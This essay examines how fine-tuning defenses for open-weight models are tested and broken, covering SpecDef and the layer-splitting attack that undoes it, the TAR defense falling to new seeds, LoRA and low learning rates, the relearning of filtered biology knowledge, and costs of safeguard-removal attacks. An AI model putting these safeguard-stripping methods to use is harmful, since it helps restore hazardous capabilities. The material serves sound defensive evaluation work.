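SpecDef, the defense that raises a model's curvature, can pass an extensive sweep over learning rates and optimizers. A weight matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches its input in different directions. Rosati and colleagues multiplied the 25 largest singular values in each of five layers of a model by a large factor. After each altered matrix, they inserted another that shrinks the signal by the same factor. Scores on general tests changed by at most about one percentage point, even with a factor of a billion.

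Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 1. With a factor of 10,000, SpecDef replaces it with two layers, one that multiplies by 10,000 and one that then multiplies by 0.0001. The output is the same, but small changes to the second number now change it a lot. With no warmup, AdamW's first step at a learning rate of 1e-5 would move that number by about 0.00001 and change the output by 10%. With a factor of one million, a first step at a rate of 1e-6 could double the output or reduce it to zero.

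The researchers tested SpecDef on an unlearned Llama model at five learning rates from 1e-6 to 3e-5. With a factor of 10,000, every run collapsed, usually within 10 to 20 steps. Three curvature-aware optimizers also failed to defeat the defense. Muon was the most effective of them, but every Muon run collapsed with a factor of 100,000. An evaluator who swept learning rates, seeds and optimizers would have found no successful attack at these strengths.

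The results for harmful fine-tuning were weaker, and they show why it is dangerous to count every collapse as a success for the defense. At a learning rate of 1e-6, the undefended model took about 293 steps to reach the attackers' target. With SpecDef at a factor of 1,000, the three runs ended after an average of 33 steps. At least one run collapsed, but not all did. The rest reached the target much faster than the undefended model did, and an attacker needs only one such run. In these tests, SpecDef made every run collapse only at a factor of one million.

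Rosati and colleagues also proved that attackers can undo SpecDef and a broad class of similar defenses. If *M* is the largest singular value among a network's *n* weight matrices, an attacker can reduce it to

*M*^(1/*k*)

by adding at most (*k* − 1) × *n* layers. With *M* = 10,000 and *k* = 4, the result is 10, because four layers that each stretch a signal by 10 have the same combined effect as one that stretches it by 10,000. The model gives the same answers as before, but ordinary learning rates work again.

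The attacker's work grows in proportion to *k*, while the factor the attacker can undo grows exponentially with *k*. If the defender raises the factor from 10,000 to 100 million, the attacker needs eight layers instead of four to reduce it to 10 per layer. In tests on one protected layer of a Llama model, training collapsed whenever the factor per layer was 1,000 or more and succeeded whenever it was about 316 or less.

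Undoing the protection can still make a model much larger. When the researchers protected every layer of a 360-million-parameter model, undoing a factor of 100,000 made it about four times as large, and undoing a factor of ten million made it about ten times as large. They lacked the computing power to repeat this on every layer of the larger Llama model. They recommend such defenses for preventing accidental misuse and deterring attackers with few resources, but do not claim security against well-resourced attackers.

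An ordinary sweep would never find this attack, because the sweep varies only how the existing network is trained, and the attack changes the network's structure.

### Attacks designed for one defense

Finding attacks like this requires understanding how the defense works. Tramèr and colleagues designed a separate attack for each of the thirteen defenses they broke. The developers of those defenses had often tested them with attacks that defeated earlier defenses, without adapting the attacks to the new ones. No single strategy was enough for all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that this kind of evaluation can't be fully automated. Even AutoAttack, which adjusts its own step size, runs the same four attacks on every model.

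One defense that looked convincing at first combined an image classifier with a separate detector for each class. If the classifier labeled an image as a cat, the cat detector had to accept it. The developers' attack first made the classifier choose a wrong class, then increased the highest score among the wrong-class detectors. But the attack could satisfy the dog detector while the classifier still chose "cat", so the defense would reject the image.

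Better hyperparameters would not have fixed this attack, because it could maximize its loss without succeeding. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time and made both the classifier and the matching detector accept it. This reduced accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%.

Evaluators of fine-tuning defenses should likewise start by identifying what the developer assumed about the attacker, then test an attack that violates that assumption. For example, TAR's developers trained it against simulated attacks without warmup, and Qi and colleagues broke it most reliably with a long warmup.

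This approach depends on the evaluator's skill and has no natural stopping point. Tramèr and colleagues gave several reasons to think that further attacks on the defense with detectors would achieve little. The defense was simple and showed no signs of masked gradients. Their attack was also simple, which made mistakes less likely. When they doubled its steps to 200 and used ten restarts, accuracy fell by only one more percentage point. They still considered 11% an experimental estimate, since no proof ruled out a better attack.

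## Writing the attacker's budget into the claim

Without a proof, an evaluator can claim only that a model withstood a certain amount of attack, and has to state how much. Qi and colleagues ask developers to specify which model changes a defense is meant to withstand and which ones they tested. They accept that a defense against a weaker attacker can still be useful. For example, it might keep people from accidentally removing a safeguard while fine-tuning a model for ordinary work.

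### Ten items to report

The attacker's budget is everything the evaluator allows the attacker: access, tools, data, computation, attempts and tuning. The ten items below describe that budget and how to judge the result. The last column names existing advice that covers each item. "Proposed" marks an item that this advice leaves out, although some researchers already report it.

| Item | What to state | A failure it would have exposed | Existing advice |
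|---|---|---|---|
| Access and tools | What the attacker can see and change, and which methods are excluded | LoRA broke TAR, but an average over 28 attacks hid this | Carlini and colleagues; Qi and colleagues |
| Search | Settings varied, their ranges, and trials per model | The original tests of RepNoise left out the lower learning rate that later broke it | Dodge and colleagues, for machine learning in general |
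| Length | Steps, batch size, tokens that count toward the loss, and distinct examples | Questions and padding diluted the original attack on RepNoise | Proposed |
| Compute | Operations, hours and money, for one run and for the whole search | TAR's fourfold delay amounted to about 96 extra steps | Proposed |
| Data | How close the training text is to the removed material | RMU did best against everyday instructions and worst against the forget set | Proposed |
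| Seeds | Number of repeats, the worst result and the spread | Repeating the developers' own attacks broke TAR | Qi and colleagues |
| Success | The score that counts, and how much general ability must remain | TAR looked safest when the model was too damaged to answer | In part: Qi and colleagues ask for broad tests of ability |
| Reference models | Results of the same search on models that the attack should break | Plain gradient descent recovered nothing from any model | Proposed |
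| Leveling off | Results with more steps | The developers' attack on adversarial logit pairing stopped too soon | Carlini and colleagues |
| Attackers | Who ran the attack, and what they knew about the defense | Thirteen defenses fell to attacks designed for them | In part: Qi and colleagues ask for attacks fitted to the defense |

A robustness claim about open weights covers every possible change to them unless it excludes some. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists several changes besides fine-tuning that can weaken safeguards, including pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging two models, and quantization (storing the weights less precisely). According to the paper, nobody has yet tested these changes adversarially against tamper-resistant training.

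The developer should also state whether the attacker can give the model documents to read. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models, which had learned little hazardous biology, could still answer questions about it when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no defense withstood an attack that combined such passages with fine-tuning.

Compute and search need separate entries because an attack can use a lot of one and little of the other. O'Brien and colleagues ran a very long fine-tuning attack, but only four times per model and at one learning rate, and reported the mean and standard deviation. In a related experiment, they found that warmup made the attacks more stable and slightly more successful.

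Means over different attack configurations are hard to interpret. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 attacks on TAR's biology safeguard fine-tuned the model on the same dataset with different settings. The mean therefore depended heavily on how many variants of that one attack the developers included.

The success criterion should specify the grader as well as the score. Hossain and colleagues scored answers with two versions of StrongREJECT's grader. With one version, the model defended with CRL and the undefended model both had an average harmfulness of 0.85 after malicious attacks. With the other, the defended model scored 0.70 and the undefended model 0.76.

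### Converting steps into operations, hours and money

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token: two to compute the model's output and four to compute the gradients. For a model with *P* weights and an attack that processes *D* tokens,

operations ≈ 6*PD*

Zloczower and colleagues' attack took 3,375 steps, each with eight sequences of up to 512 tokens, so it processed at most 13.8 million tokens. Full fine-tuning of a model with 8 billion weights on that many tokens would take about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. The attack used LoRA, which needs roughly a third fewer operations because it skips the gradients for the frozen weights.

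The H100, an Nvidia accelerator introduced in 2022, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. O'Brien and colleagues averaged 558 trillion when they trained their models from scratch on H100s. They also used about 8.3 operations per weight and token instead of six, mainly because they recalculated some intermediate results to save memory.

Their spending gives a rough upper limit on the price. All the project's pretraining runs came under a contract worth $476,000. At the speed they measured, the models they released account for about 68,000 H100-hours, so an hour cost them at most about $7. At that price, the 3,375-step attack would cost:

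| Assumption | Time on one H100 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 11 minutes | $1.30 |
| Speed measured in pretraining | 20 minutes | $2.30 |
| The same speed, with recalculation | 27 minutes | $3.20 |
| Pace of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attack | 1.8 hours | $12.60 |

The last row scales down their 17-hour attack, which ran on two H200 accelerators. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. Fine-tuning often uses hardware less efficiently than pretraining, and some of the 17 hours may have gone to testing the model during the run.

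Half an hour is therefore a reasonable estimate for efficient code on an H100, and newer accelerators are faster. Full fine-tuning of a model this size with AdamW usually needs more memory than one H100 has, so the attacker would have to split the work across several. The total accelerator-hours would be about the same.

At these rates, 1,000 steps cost between $1 and $4, so a developer who says a safeguard withstands 1,000 steps of this size is claiming that it withstands a few dollars' worth of computation. Casper and colleagues warn that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

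Step counts are also a poor way to compare attacks, because batch sizes differ. O'Brien and colleagues compiled the largest batch sizes and step counts from earlier attacks on safeguards for hazardous biology. Łucki and colleagues trained on one example at a time for up to 3,000 steps, or at most 3,000 examples. Tamirisa and colleagues trained for up to 500 steps in batches of up to 128, which could mean as many as 64,000 examples. Qi and colleagues' attacks on TAR took only 1,000 steps, but those with batches of 64 processed 64,000 sequences. Zloczower and colleagues processed only 27,000 in 3,375 steps.

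Computing costs don't include the work of finding suitable training text. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether needing this data would hold back many attackers. If it would, a defense that fails after $3 of training might still stop people who can't assemble the data.

### How others limit the attacker

Makers of safes face the same problem, since any safe can be opened given enough time. Tests for the 15-minute TL-15 rating count only the time that tools are in use, not time spent planning. A limit on training computation also leaves out the weeks a researcher might spend studying a defense before attacking it. This is one reason to report who the attackers were and what they knew.

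The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, take more of the attacker's effort into account. Evaluators give an attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge and equipment it requires, and for how hard it is to get access to the product. The more points the easiest successful attack gets, the better the product's rating.

By this measure, many attacks on open-weight models would score very low. Unlimited access and public information add no points. If a proficient attacker (3 points) succeeded within a week (1 point) using specialized equipment (4 points), the total would be 8, below the 10 a product needs for the lowest rating. A defense could get a better score by forcing attackers to spend months or bring in several experts, even if each training run used little compute.

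In its 2025 guidance on safeguards against misuse, the UK AI Security Institute also asks developers to state which attackers a safeguard is meant to stop, and what they assume about those attackers, before collecting evidence that it works.

OpenAI set a much larger budget when it tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, before releasing it in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. The attacker could spend at least $1 million on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. At $7 an hour, $1 million buys about 140,000 H100-hours, roughly 300,000 times what the half-hour attack used.

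After training that rewarded compliance, the model refused almost no unsafe requests, and the researchers needed only "mild hyperparameter tuning" to achieve this without reducing its abilities. OpenAI's claim was about how dangerous an attacker could make the model. The fine-tuned model scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and it was one point ahead on that test. OpenAI had already judged o3 below the level of risk it calls "High". According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach that level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

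This claim specifies an attacker and an outcome. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model with published results from hostile fine-tuning before release. But O'Brien and colleagues note that the paper gives no figures for steps, batch size or number of examples. The million-dollar budget describes the simulated attacker, so it doesn't show how much computation the tests used.

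Wallace and colleagues shared only high-level details of their procedure, partly because a full description could help attackers. A developer with this concern could still publish totals, such as the number of trials and operations, without the data or the full procedure.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three rival open-weight models, but did not fine-tune the rivals or give them the same tools. It acknowledges that this underestimates what an attacker could do with them. The underestimate makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it doesn't undermine OpenAI's conclusion that releasing gpt-oss added little risk.

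### Fixed budgets and fixed settings

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* argues for giving every model the same small attack. The researchers kept the attack small so that the results would reflect how easily the unlearned knowledge returns, and they used identical settings so that they could compare the amounts recovered. Searching separately for the best attack on each model might seem to make that comparison unfair.

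This is a good argument for fixing the budget but a weaker one for fixing the settings, which may suit one model far better than another. An evaluator could keep the 50 documents and the step limit but give every model ten trials and choose the learning rate separately for each model. All the models would still face the same budget.

The extra trials would need little computation. If each document is cut to 512 tokens, running 65 steps with four documents per step on a model with 8 billion weights takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. That is about 11 seconds of work at the speed O'Brien and colleagues measured, though loading and testing the models would take longer. The researchers' analysis of how unlearning changed each model's internals took two to three hours at this size.

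The amount recovered can also mislead if it is the only measure. The fixed attack raised accuracy on the removed material by 27 percentage points for RMU, 30 for a variant called Adaptive-RMU, and about one point or less for six other methods. Three of those six had barely changed the model, so there was nothing to recover, and the other three had ruined it. Ranking the methods only by recovery would put all six ahead of RMU. The researchers avoided this mistake by also measuring how much each method had changed the model, including its response to ordinary text.

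### The cost of a search

Small research groups may not be able to afford a search for every model. Forty trials of the half-hour attack take about 18 H100-hours and cost at most $130, or about $500 at the slower pace. But forty trials of O'Brien and colleagues' attack would take 1,360 accelerator-hours and cost about $9,500 at the same hourly price. Hossain and colleagues ran their searches on a cluster provided by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

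The developer of a defense has often already run a comparable number of attack steps. TAR's training simulates 48,000, compared with 40,000 for forty attacks of 1,000 steps each.

A modest search can also find strong attacks. Hossain and colleagues ran 30 trials on each of two larger models, using LoRA and only 64 harmful examples. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached a harmfulness score of 0.93 and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.83 and 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter versions.

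Kuo and colleagues directly measured how the number of trials affects an attack. They used abliteration, which needs no training because it edits the weights to remove the direction in the model's activations associated with refusal. Abliteration raised the attack success rate to three to five times the rate with no attack. The researchers then limited the attacker to a given number of configurations, which they either drew at random or chose by their success on separate validation data. The attack remained effective across model sizes even with few configurations.

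Groups can also share the work. Hossain and colleagues' public toolkit runs a list of attacks on a model from a single script, so a group with little computing power could run its few trials near settings that have worked before. This might still miss the best attack on a new defense, and Casper and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows which configurations are essential and which are redundant. A group that can run only five trials should report that number and limit its claim accordingly.

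### Attackers with unlimited training

Casper and colleagues write that an attacker with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. They conclude that practical defenses can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently difficult. Robustness claims should therefore state the attacker's budget, since it may be unfair to call a defense broken when every defense would eventually fail. Readers can then judge a defense by how much more data and fine-tuning an attacker needs because of it.

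The cost of training a comparable model from scratch sets a practical upper limit on the attacker's budget, since an attacker could do that instead. Training each of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 3.1 × 10²² operations, or 15,600 H100-hours, and cost at most $110,000. Some of the models withstood a fine-tuning attack of 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion used in their original training. A defense that forced attackers to spend a tenth of the original training cost would be a big improvement, even though it would still fail against someone willing to pay that much.

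A defense that costs $10,000 to break adds little overall protection if attackers can get the same knowledge more cheaply from another open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with competing models for this reason.

### A vague claim, rewritten

Suppose a developer announces that an unlearned model with 8 billion weights "withstands thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning". With invented results, a bounded version might read:

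> An attacker who fine-tunes this model on related biology papers, using at most 37 H100-hours in total and 28 million tokens per run, is unlikely to raise its WMDP-Bio accuracy above 35% while keeping at least 90% of the original model's MMLU accuracy. The attacker may use full fine-tuning or LoRA. The claim does not cover pruning, merging, changes to the network's structure, or prompts that include documents. Two outside researchers tested the claim for two weeks, with access to the weights, the training code and a full description of the defense. They trained on 9,000 passages from papers in the same fields as the removed material, excluding the removed documents and any text containing test answers. They ran 40 trials with AdamW, at peak learning rates from 1e-6 to 1e-4, with 0 to 300 warmup steps and either constant or cosine schedules. Each trial took 3,375 steps of eight 512-token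 sequences, or 13.8 million tokens, and every token counted toward the loss. They repeated the three strongest configurations with ten new seeds each, then ran the strongest for twice as many steps, with a new schedule and five seeds. No run met both conditions. In the 30 repeats, WMDP-Bio accuracy ended between 26% and 33%, and MMLU accuracy stayed above the 90% threshold. In the longer runs, WMDP-Bio accuracy reached at most 34%. The same 40-trial search raised WMDP-Bio accuracy from 29% to 61% on a version of the model unlearned with RMU, and from 26% to 31% on a model that had never seen the removed material. One trial took about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ operations and half an hour on an H100, and cost $3. All the attacks on the defended model together took about 5.3 × 10¹⁹ operations and 37 H100-hours, and cost $260.

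Ten failures in a row are still weak evidence, because they are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% per run. If a single success would be serious, the developer should add more seeds.

Unlike the original announcement, this version makes clear what would refute it. The claim is false if someone stays within the budget and reaches 60% with a different warmup. Reaching 60% by training on the removed documents would not refute it, because the claim covers only attackers who don't have those documents.

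## Auditing published claims

Readers can check much of a robustness claim without running code by comparing the abstract with the threat model, the result of each attack and the settings in the appendix. Archives often keep a paper's earlier versions, which show what the researchers changed after outside tests.

### TAR's claim before and after outside testing

Tamirisa and colleagues posted their paper on TAR on August 1, 2024, and revised it three times. The last revision, on February 10, 2025, came two months after Qi and colleagues broke the defense with new seeds and schedules.

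| | August 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance claimed in the abstract | "thousands of steps" | "hundreds of steps" |
| Attacker's limit in the threat model | For example, 1,000 to 5,000 steps | For example, 500 steps |
| Test attacks on the biology model | 28 | 26 |
| Average WMDP-Bio accuracy after the attacks | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| Conclusion of the abstract | Tamper resistance is "a tractable problem" | "progress on tamper-resistance is possible" |

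The revision dropped the two longest attacks, which had trained for 5,000 steps on biology text that TAR's training never used, and cut the other 26 from 1,000 steps to 500. Average accuracy after the attacks still rose by about four points. The developers had also retrained the model on cleaned data, corrected the fault in the seeds and repeated every attack three times, so a reader can't tell which change caused the rise.

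Of the ten items in an attacker's budget, the revision corrected the attack length and clarified the attacker's tools by limiting the claim to fine-tuning. Both versions listed the data for each attack and reported results from the same attacks on other unlearned models. The revision partly addressed seeds, since it gives the mean of three runs but not the worst run. It also added loss curves from five longer runs, which help readers judge whether the attack had leveled off.

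The threat model still gives the compute limit only in steps, not in operations or cost. The developers ran a fixed list of attacks instead of searching for the best settings against each model. They also did not define what score counts as a successful attack or limit how much general ability the attacker may lose.

The 500-step limit also warrants some caution, because it matches the point where the developers' five repeated runs began to diverge. Researchers may narrow a claim to fit their results, but they then need to test the narrower claim with new attacks.

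The most useful evidence in the revised paper is its chart of individual attacks on the biology model. The undefended model scores about 71%, and guessing scores 25%:

| Attack on TAR | WMDP-Bio accuracy afterward |
|---|---|
| LoRA, at two learning rates | 68% and 62% |
| Learning rate of 2e-6, with and without warmup | 61% and 60% |
| Cosine schedule with restarts, at two learning rates | 53% and 52% |
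| Adadelta optimizer, at two learning rates | 44% and 43% |
| The other 18 attacks | 24% to 30% |

Both versions say that accuracy stayed "near random chance for nearly all attacks". In the revised results, this was true of 18 of the 26 attacks. Six attacks raised accuracy above 50%, and the best one recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. These results conflict with the abstract's statement that adversaries cannot remove the safeguards after hundreds of steps. Tamirisa and colleagues do acknowledge in their analysis that TAR's robustness to LoRA and to some unfamiliar learning rates varies.

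The eight most effective attacks all differed from those simulated in TAR's training. For example, the learning rate of 2e-6 was a tenth of the lowest simulated rate. An average over all 26 attacks hides this pattern.

Averaging over three seeds hides less in this case. If failed runs score about 25%, no run in a set of three that averages 30% can have scored above about 40%. So none of the 18 low averages includes a full recovery, although three failures are too few to rule out a recovery in later runs.

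### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its training data

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues proposed keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model from the start. They used another language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology and related subjects. A program then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of these terms.

The strong filter removed every flagged document, 8.4% of those in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The weak filter was the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

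Filtering lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy without any noticeable loss of general ability. The last column covers the researchers' subset of 868 harder-to-guess questions:

| Model | All questions | Guessable questions | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

In their abstract, O'Brien and colleagues claim "substantial resistance" to up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on biothreat-related text. They tested this with an attack that used the same documents that had supplied the filter's key terms, so the attack data was very close to what the filter removed. Adding Wikipedia text did not make the attack more effective.

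The researchers say they did their best to make the attacks strong, and they acknowledge that other attacks might recover more. But they report only one learning rate for this attack, 2e-5, so a reader can't tell whether it was the best choice.

The researchers also attacked the models' activations directly, with 64 steps at a rate of 1e-3. This worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed when the model had to score each answer without seeing the others. They suspect the attack taught the model general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

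### Checking the comparison with earlier attacks

O'Brien and colleagues compared their attack with earlier ones to show that it was unusually long. These are some of their rows, with a last column that multiplies batch size by steps:

| Paper | Distinct examples | Largest batch | Most steps | Batch × steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
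| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

The comparison leaves out learning rates, seeds and the number of trials, so it ranks the attacks by length and not by strength.

The row for TAR uses the revised paper. In the August 2024 version, the longest attacks ran for 5,000 steps in batches of 64, or 320,000 examples, twice as many as in *Deep Ignorance*. These could all have been different, since the dataset held almost 600,000 examples. Each example was about 256 tokens long, for a total of about 82 million tokens, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The *Deep Ignorance* attack is still the longest in steps and tokens, but it used the most examples only if TAR's longest tests, which its developers withdrew, are excluded.

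The figure of 54,258 examples is also doubtful. It matches the size of a collection that TAR's developers used for simulated attacks during training. None of the revised test attacks could have used more than 32,000 distinct examples. This mistake doesn't affect the main result, but it shows why readers should check comparison tables against the original papers.

### The 2026 retest of the filtered model

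Rosati and colleagues included the strongly filtered model in their relearning tests. At a learning rate of 1e-5, it reached only 47.6% after 510 steps. At 3e-5, it reached 61.8% in about 126 steps. This looks like a clear refutation of a claim about 10,000 steps, but the two evaluations differ in much more than the learning rate:

| | Original attack | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Scientific documents on hazardous biology | 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions with answers |
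| Learning rates | 2e-5 | Five rates from 1e-6 to 3e-5 |
| Batch size | 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens | 6 questions |
| Length | About 9,300 steps | At most 510 steps |
| Repeats | Two runs with full fine-tuning, two with LoRA | Three seeds, full fine-tuning |
| Test | Questions chosen to prevent guessing | 255 other WMDP-Bio questions, including guessable ones |

The model was trained on 756 questions in 126 steps, less than one pass through the training set. It exceeded 60% after training on very little text, but that text closely resembled the test.

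The result at a learning rate of 1e-5 may not reflect any new biology knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, and a model could learn to do that from the training questions. That learning rate was also the lowest at which the unfiltered model learned effectively, so a failure there is weak evidence about the filter.

The result at 3e-5 is harder to explain this way. About 32% of WMDP-Bio questions are guessable. Suppose the 255 test questions have the same mix, and the attack taught the model to answer every guessable question correctly but nothing else. Its total score would be

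0.318 × 100% + 0.682 × 34.7% ≈ 55.5%

To reach 61.8%, it would also need about 44% on the remaining questions, slightly more than the unfiltered model scored before any attack. The model therefore probably learned something beyond the obvious shortcuts. Some of what it learned may have come from training questions that overlapped with test questions, a problem Deeb and Roger had to correct in their own version of WMDP.

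Chance could also account for part of the difference. With 255 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about three points. Each run stopped as soon as its score passed 60%, which favors lucky results.

The attacks at both learning rates used the same data, so the retest shows that the choice of rate can change the outcome. It is less clear whether the lower rate would have failed in a longer run. Multiplying the rate by the number of steps gives 0.0051 for the lower rate and 0.0038 for the higher one, which are close enough that learning rate decay could reverse their order.

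Read literally, the abstract's claim is too broad. The WMDP-Bio questions used in the retest are "biothreat-related text", and the attack stayed far below both 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. But the retest doesn't contradict what O'Brien and colleagues measured, which was resistance to training on scientific documents at a learning rate of 2e-5. These two papers alone don't establish how training on those documents at 3e-5, or on the questions at 2e-5, would affect the model.

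A few more runs would resolve most of this uncertainty. Training on the documents at 3e-5 would isolate the effect of the learning rate, and training the unfiltered model on the questions would give a fair baseline. Testing the retrained model without showing it the answer choices would help separate knowledge of biology from skill at multiple-choice tests.

The difference in data also affects the practical risk. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training text may be an attacker's main obstacle, since creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000. The retest needed only a few hundred public questions, but a higher score on such questions doesn't by itself make a model dangerous.

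### How recent papers describe relearning attacks

The next table applies the same kind of reading to six papers from 2025 and 2026 that tested unlearned models:

| Paper | Learning rates and length | Attack data | Score reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) | One rate, about 65 steps | 50 documents from the removed material | Accuracy regained under one setting |
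| Yoon and colleagues (2026) | One rate, 4 to 30 steps | Texts more or less related to the removed topic | Best score at any step |
| Tang and Khanna (2026) | 64 steps | 40 of 400 forgotten examples | Average recovery, with the range over three seeds |
| *Erase or Hide?* (2025) | A separate range of rates for each kind of data | 10% or 30% of the forget set, or 1,000 everyday instructions | Highest accuracy during retraining, averaged over three runs |
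| *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) | Five optimizer settings at 1e-4, plus AdamW at 1e-5; one or ten passes | All the TOFU questions | A separate score for each configuration |
| Rosati and colleagues (2026) | Five rates, up to 510 steps | 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions | Mean and standard deviation over three seeds |

The TRIAGE attack can only rank models under its small budget, and Yoon and colleagues' short runs can only compare training texts. Neither evaluation can show that a model resists a determined attacker.

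Tang and Khanna report the range across seeds, which shows that their technique slows relearning by more than the variation between runs.

*Erase or Hide?* comes closer to measuring what an attacker could achieve, because it varies the learning rate and keeps the best point in each run. However, it then averages over three runs, and its celebrity test is too short for small gaps between methods to be good evidence that one is better.

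*Distance Is Not Enough* reports each configuration separately, so a reader can set aside the ones that recovered almost nothing from any model.

Rosati and colleagues tried the most learning rates. Their results are strong evidence that most of these defenses fail quickly when an attacker trains the model on text that resembles the test, but they are not strong evidence that the original knowledge was still in the weights.

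Their standard deviations also let a reader partly reconstruct the individual runs. For a model unlearned with gradient difference and attacked at 5e-6, they report an average of 223 steps with a standard deviation of 248, and an average final accuracy of 57.4% with a standard deviation of 6.7 points. No run could exceed 510 steps, and only one combination fits all four numbers well: two runs passed the 60% target after about 80 steps each, and the third used all 510 steps and ended near 50%. The third run pulls the average accuracy below the target, but an attacker would keep one of the first two.

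### Why developers and outside testers disagree

Casper and colleagues' review contrasts developers' claims that their models withstand thousands of attack steps with outside findings that several hundred are enough to succeed. Both numbers can be correct for the same model, because developers usually report the longest attack that failed, while outside testers report the shortest that succeeded. One attack on TAR made no progress in 1,000 steps, but Rosati and colleagues broke the defense in 66 steps using different training text and a learning rate of 1e-5.

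The headline numbers are poor evidence of dishonesty or carelessness. But the shortest successful attack within the threat model matters more to an attacker than those numbers do.

Developers also choose many of their test attacks while they are still building the defense. Tamirisa and colleagues report that they settled on many of their attacks early and added others that had broken intermediate versions of TAR. One of these added attacks trained the model on both hazardous and harmless text. Adding a similar attack to TAR's training lowered average accuracy from 58.7% to 29.7% across the two test attacks of this kind, and from 44.9% to 35.2% across all 26.

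Fixing known weaknesses is a sensible way to improve a defense. The final test then includes the attacks that guided this work, so its average score probably overstates resistance to attacks the developers haven't thought of. An outside tester starts with the finished model and can look for attacks the developers missed.

Differences in the threat model explain some of the remaining gap, as in the retest of the filtered model. They can't explain all of it, because Qi and colleagues broke TAR by repeating the developers' own attacks with new random seeds.

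Outside results may also be biased, because researchers who break a well-known defense have an interesting paper to publish, while those who try and fail may publish nothing. Published attacks could therefore make defenses look weaker than a complete record would. This matters little when one successful attack is enough to refute a claim, but it matters for estimates of how long defenses typically last.

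Attackers also vary in how independent they are of the defense they test. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien led the filtering and the attacks were led by Stephen Casper, who also led the review that described the gap. Dividing the work gave the attacker some distance from the defense, but both researchers had an interest in the result. Domenic Rosati led the development of RepNoise and helped to break it two years later, but the 2026 paper that reported the break also introduced a new defense, SpecDef, which looked better when the older ones failed.

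A shared set of attacks would give developers less freedom to choose favorable tests. Hossain and colleagues built *TamperBench* because researchers had no systematic way to compare tamper resistance. Developers can still train against a public benchmark, so outside testers would also need some attacks the developers haven't seen.
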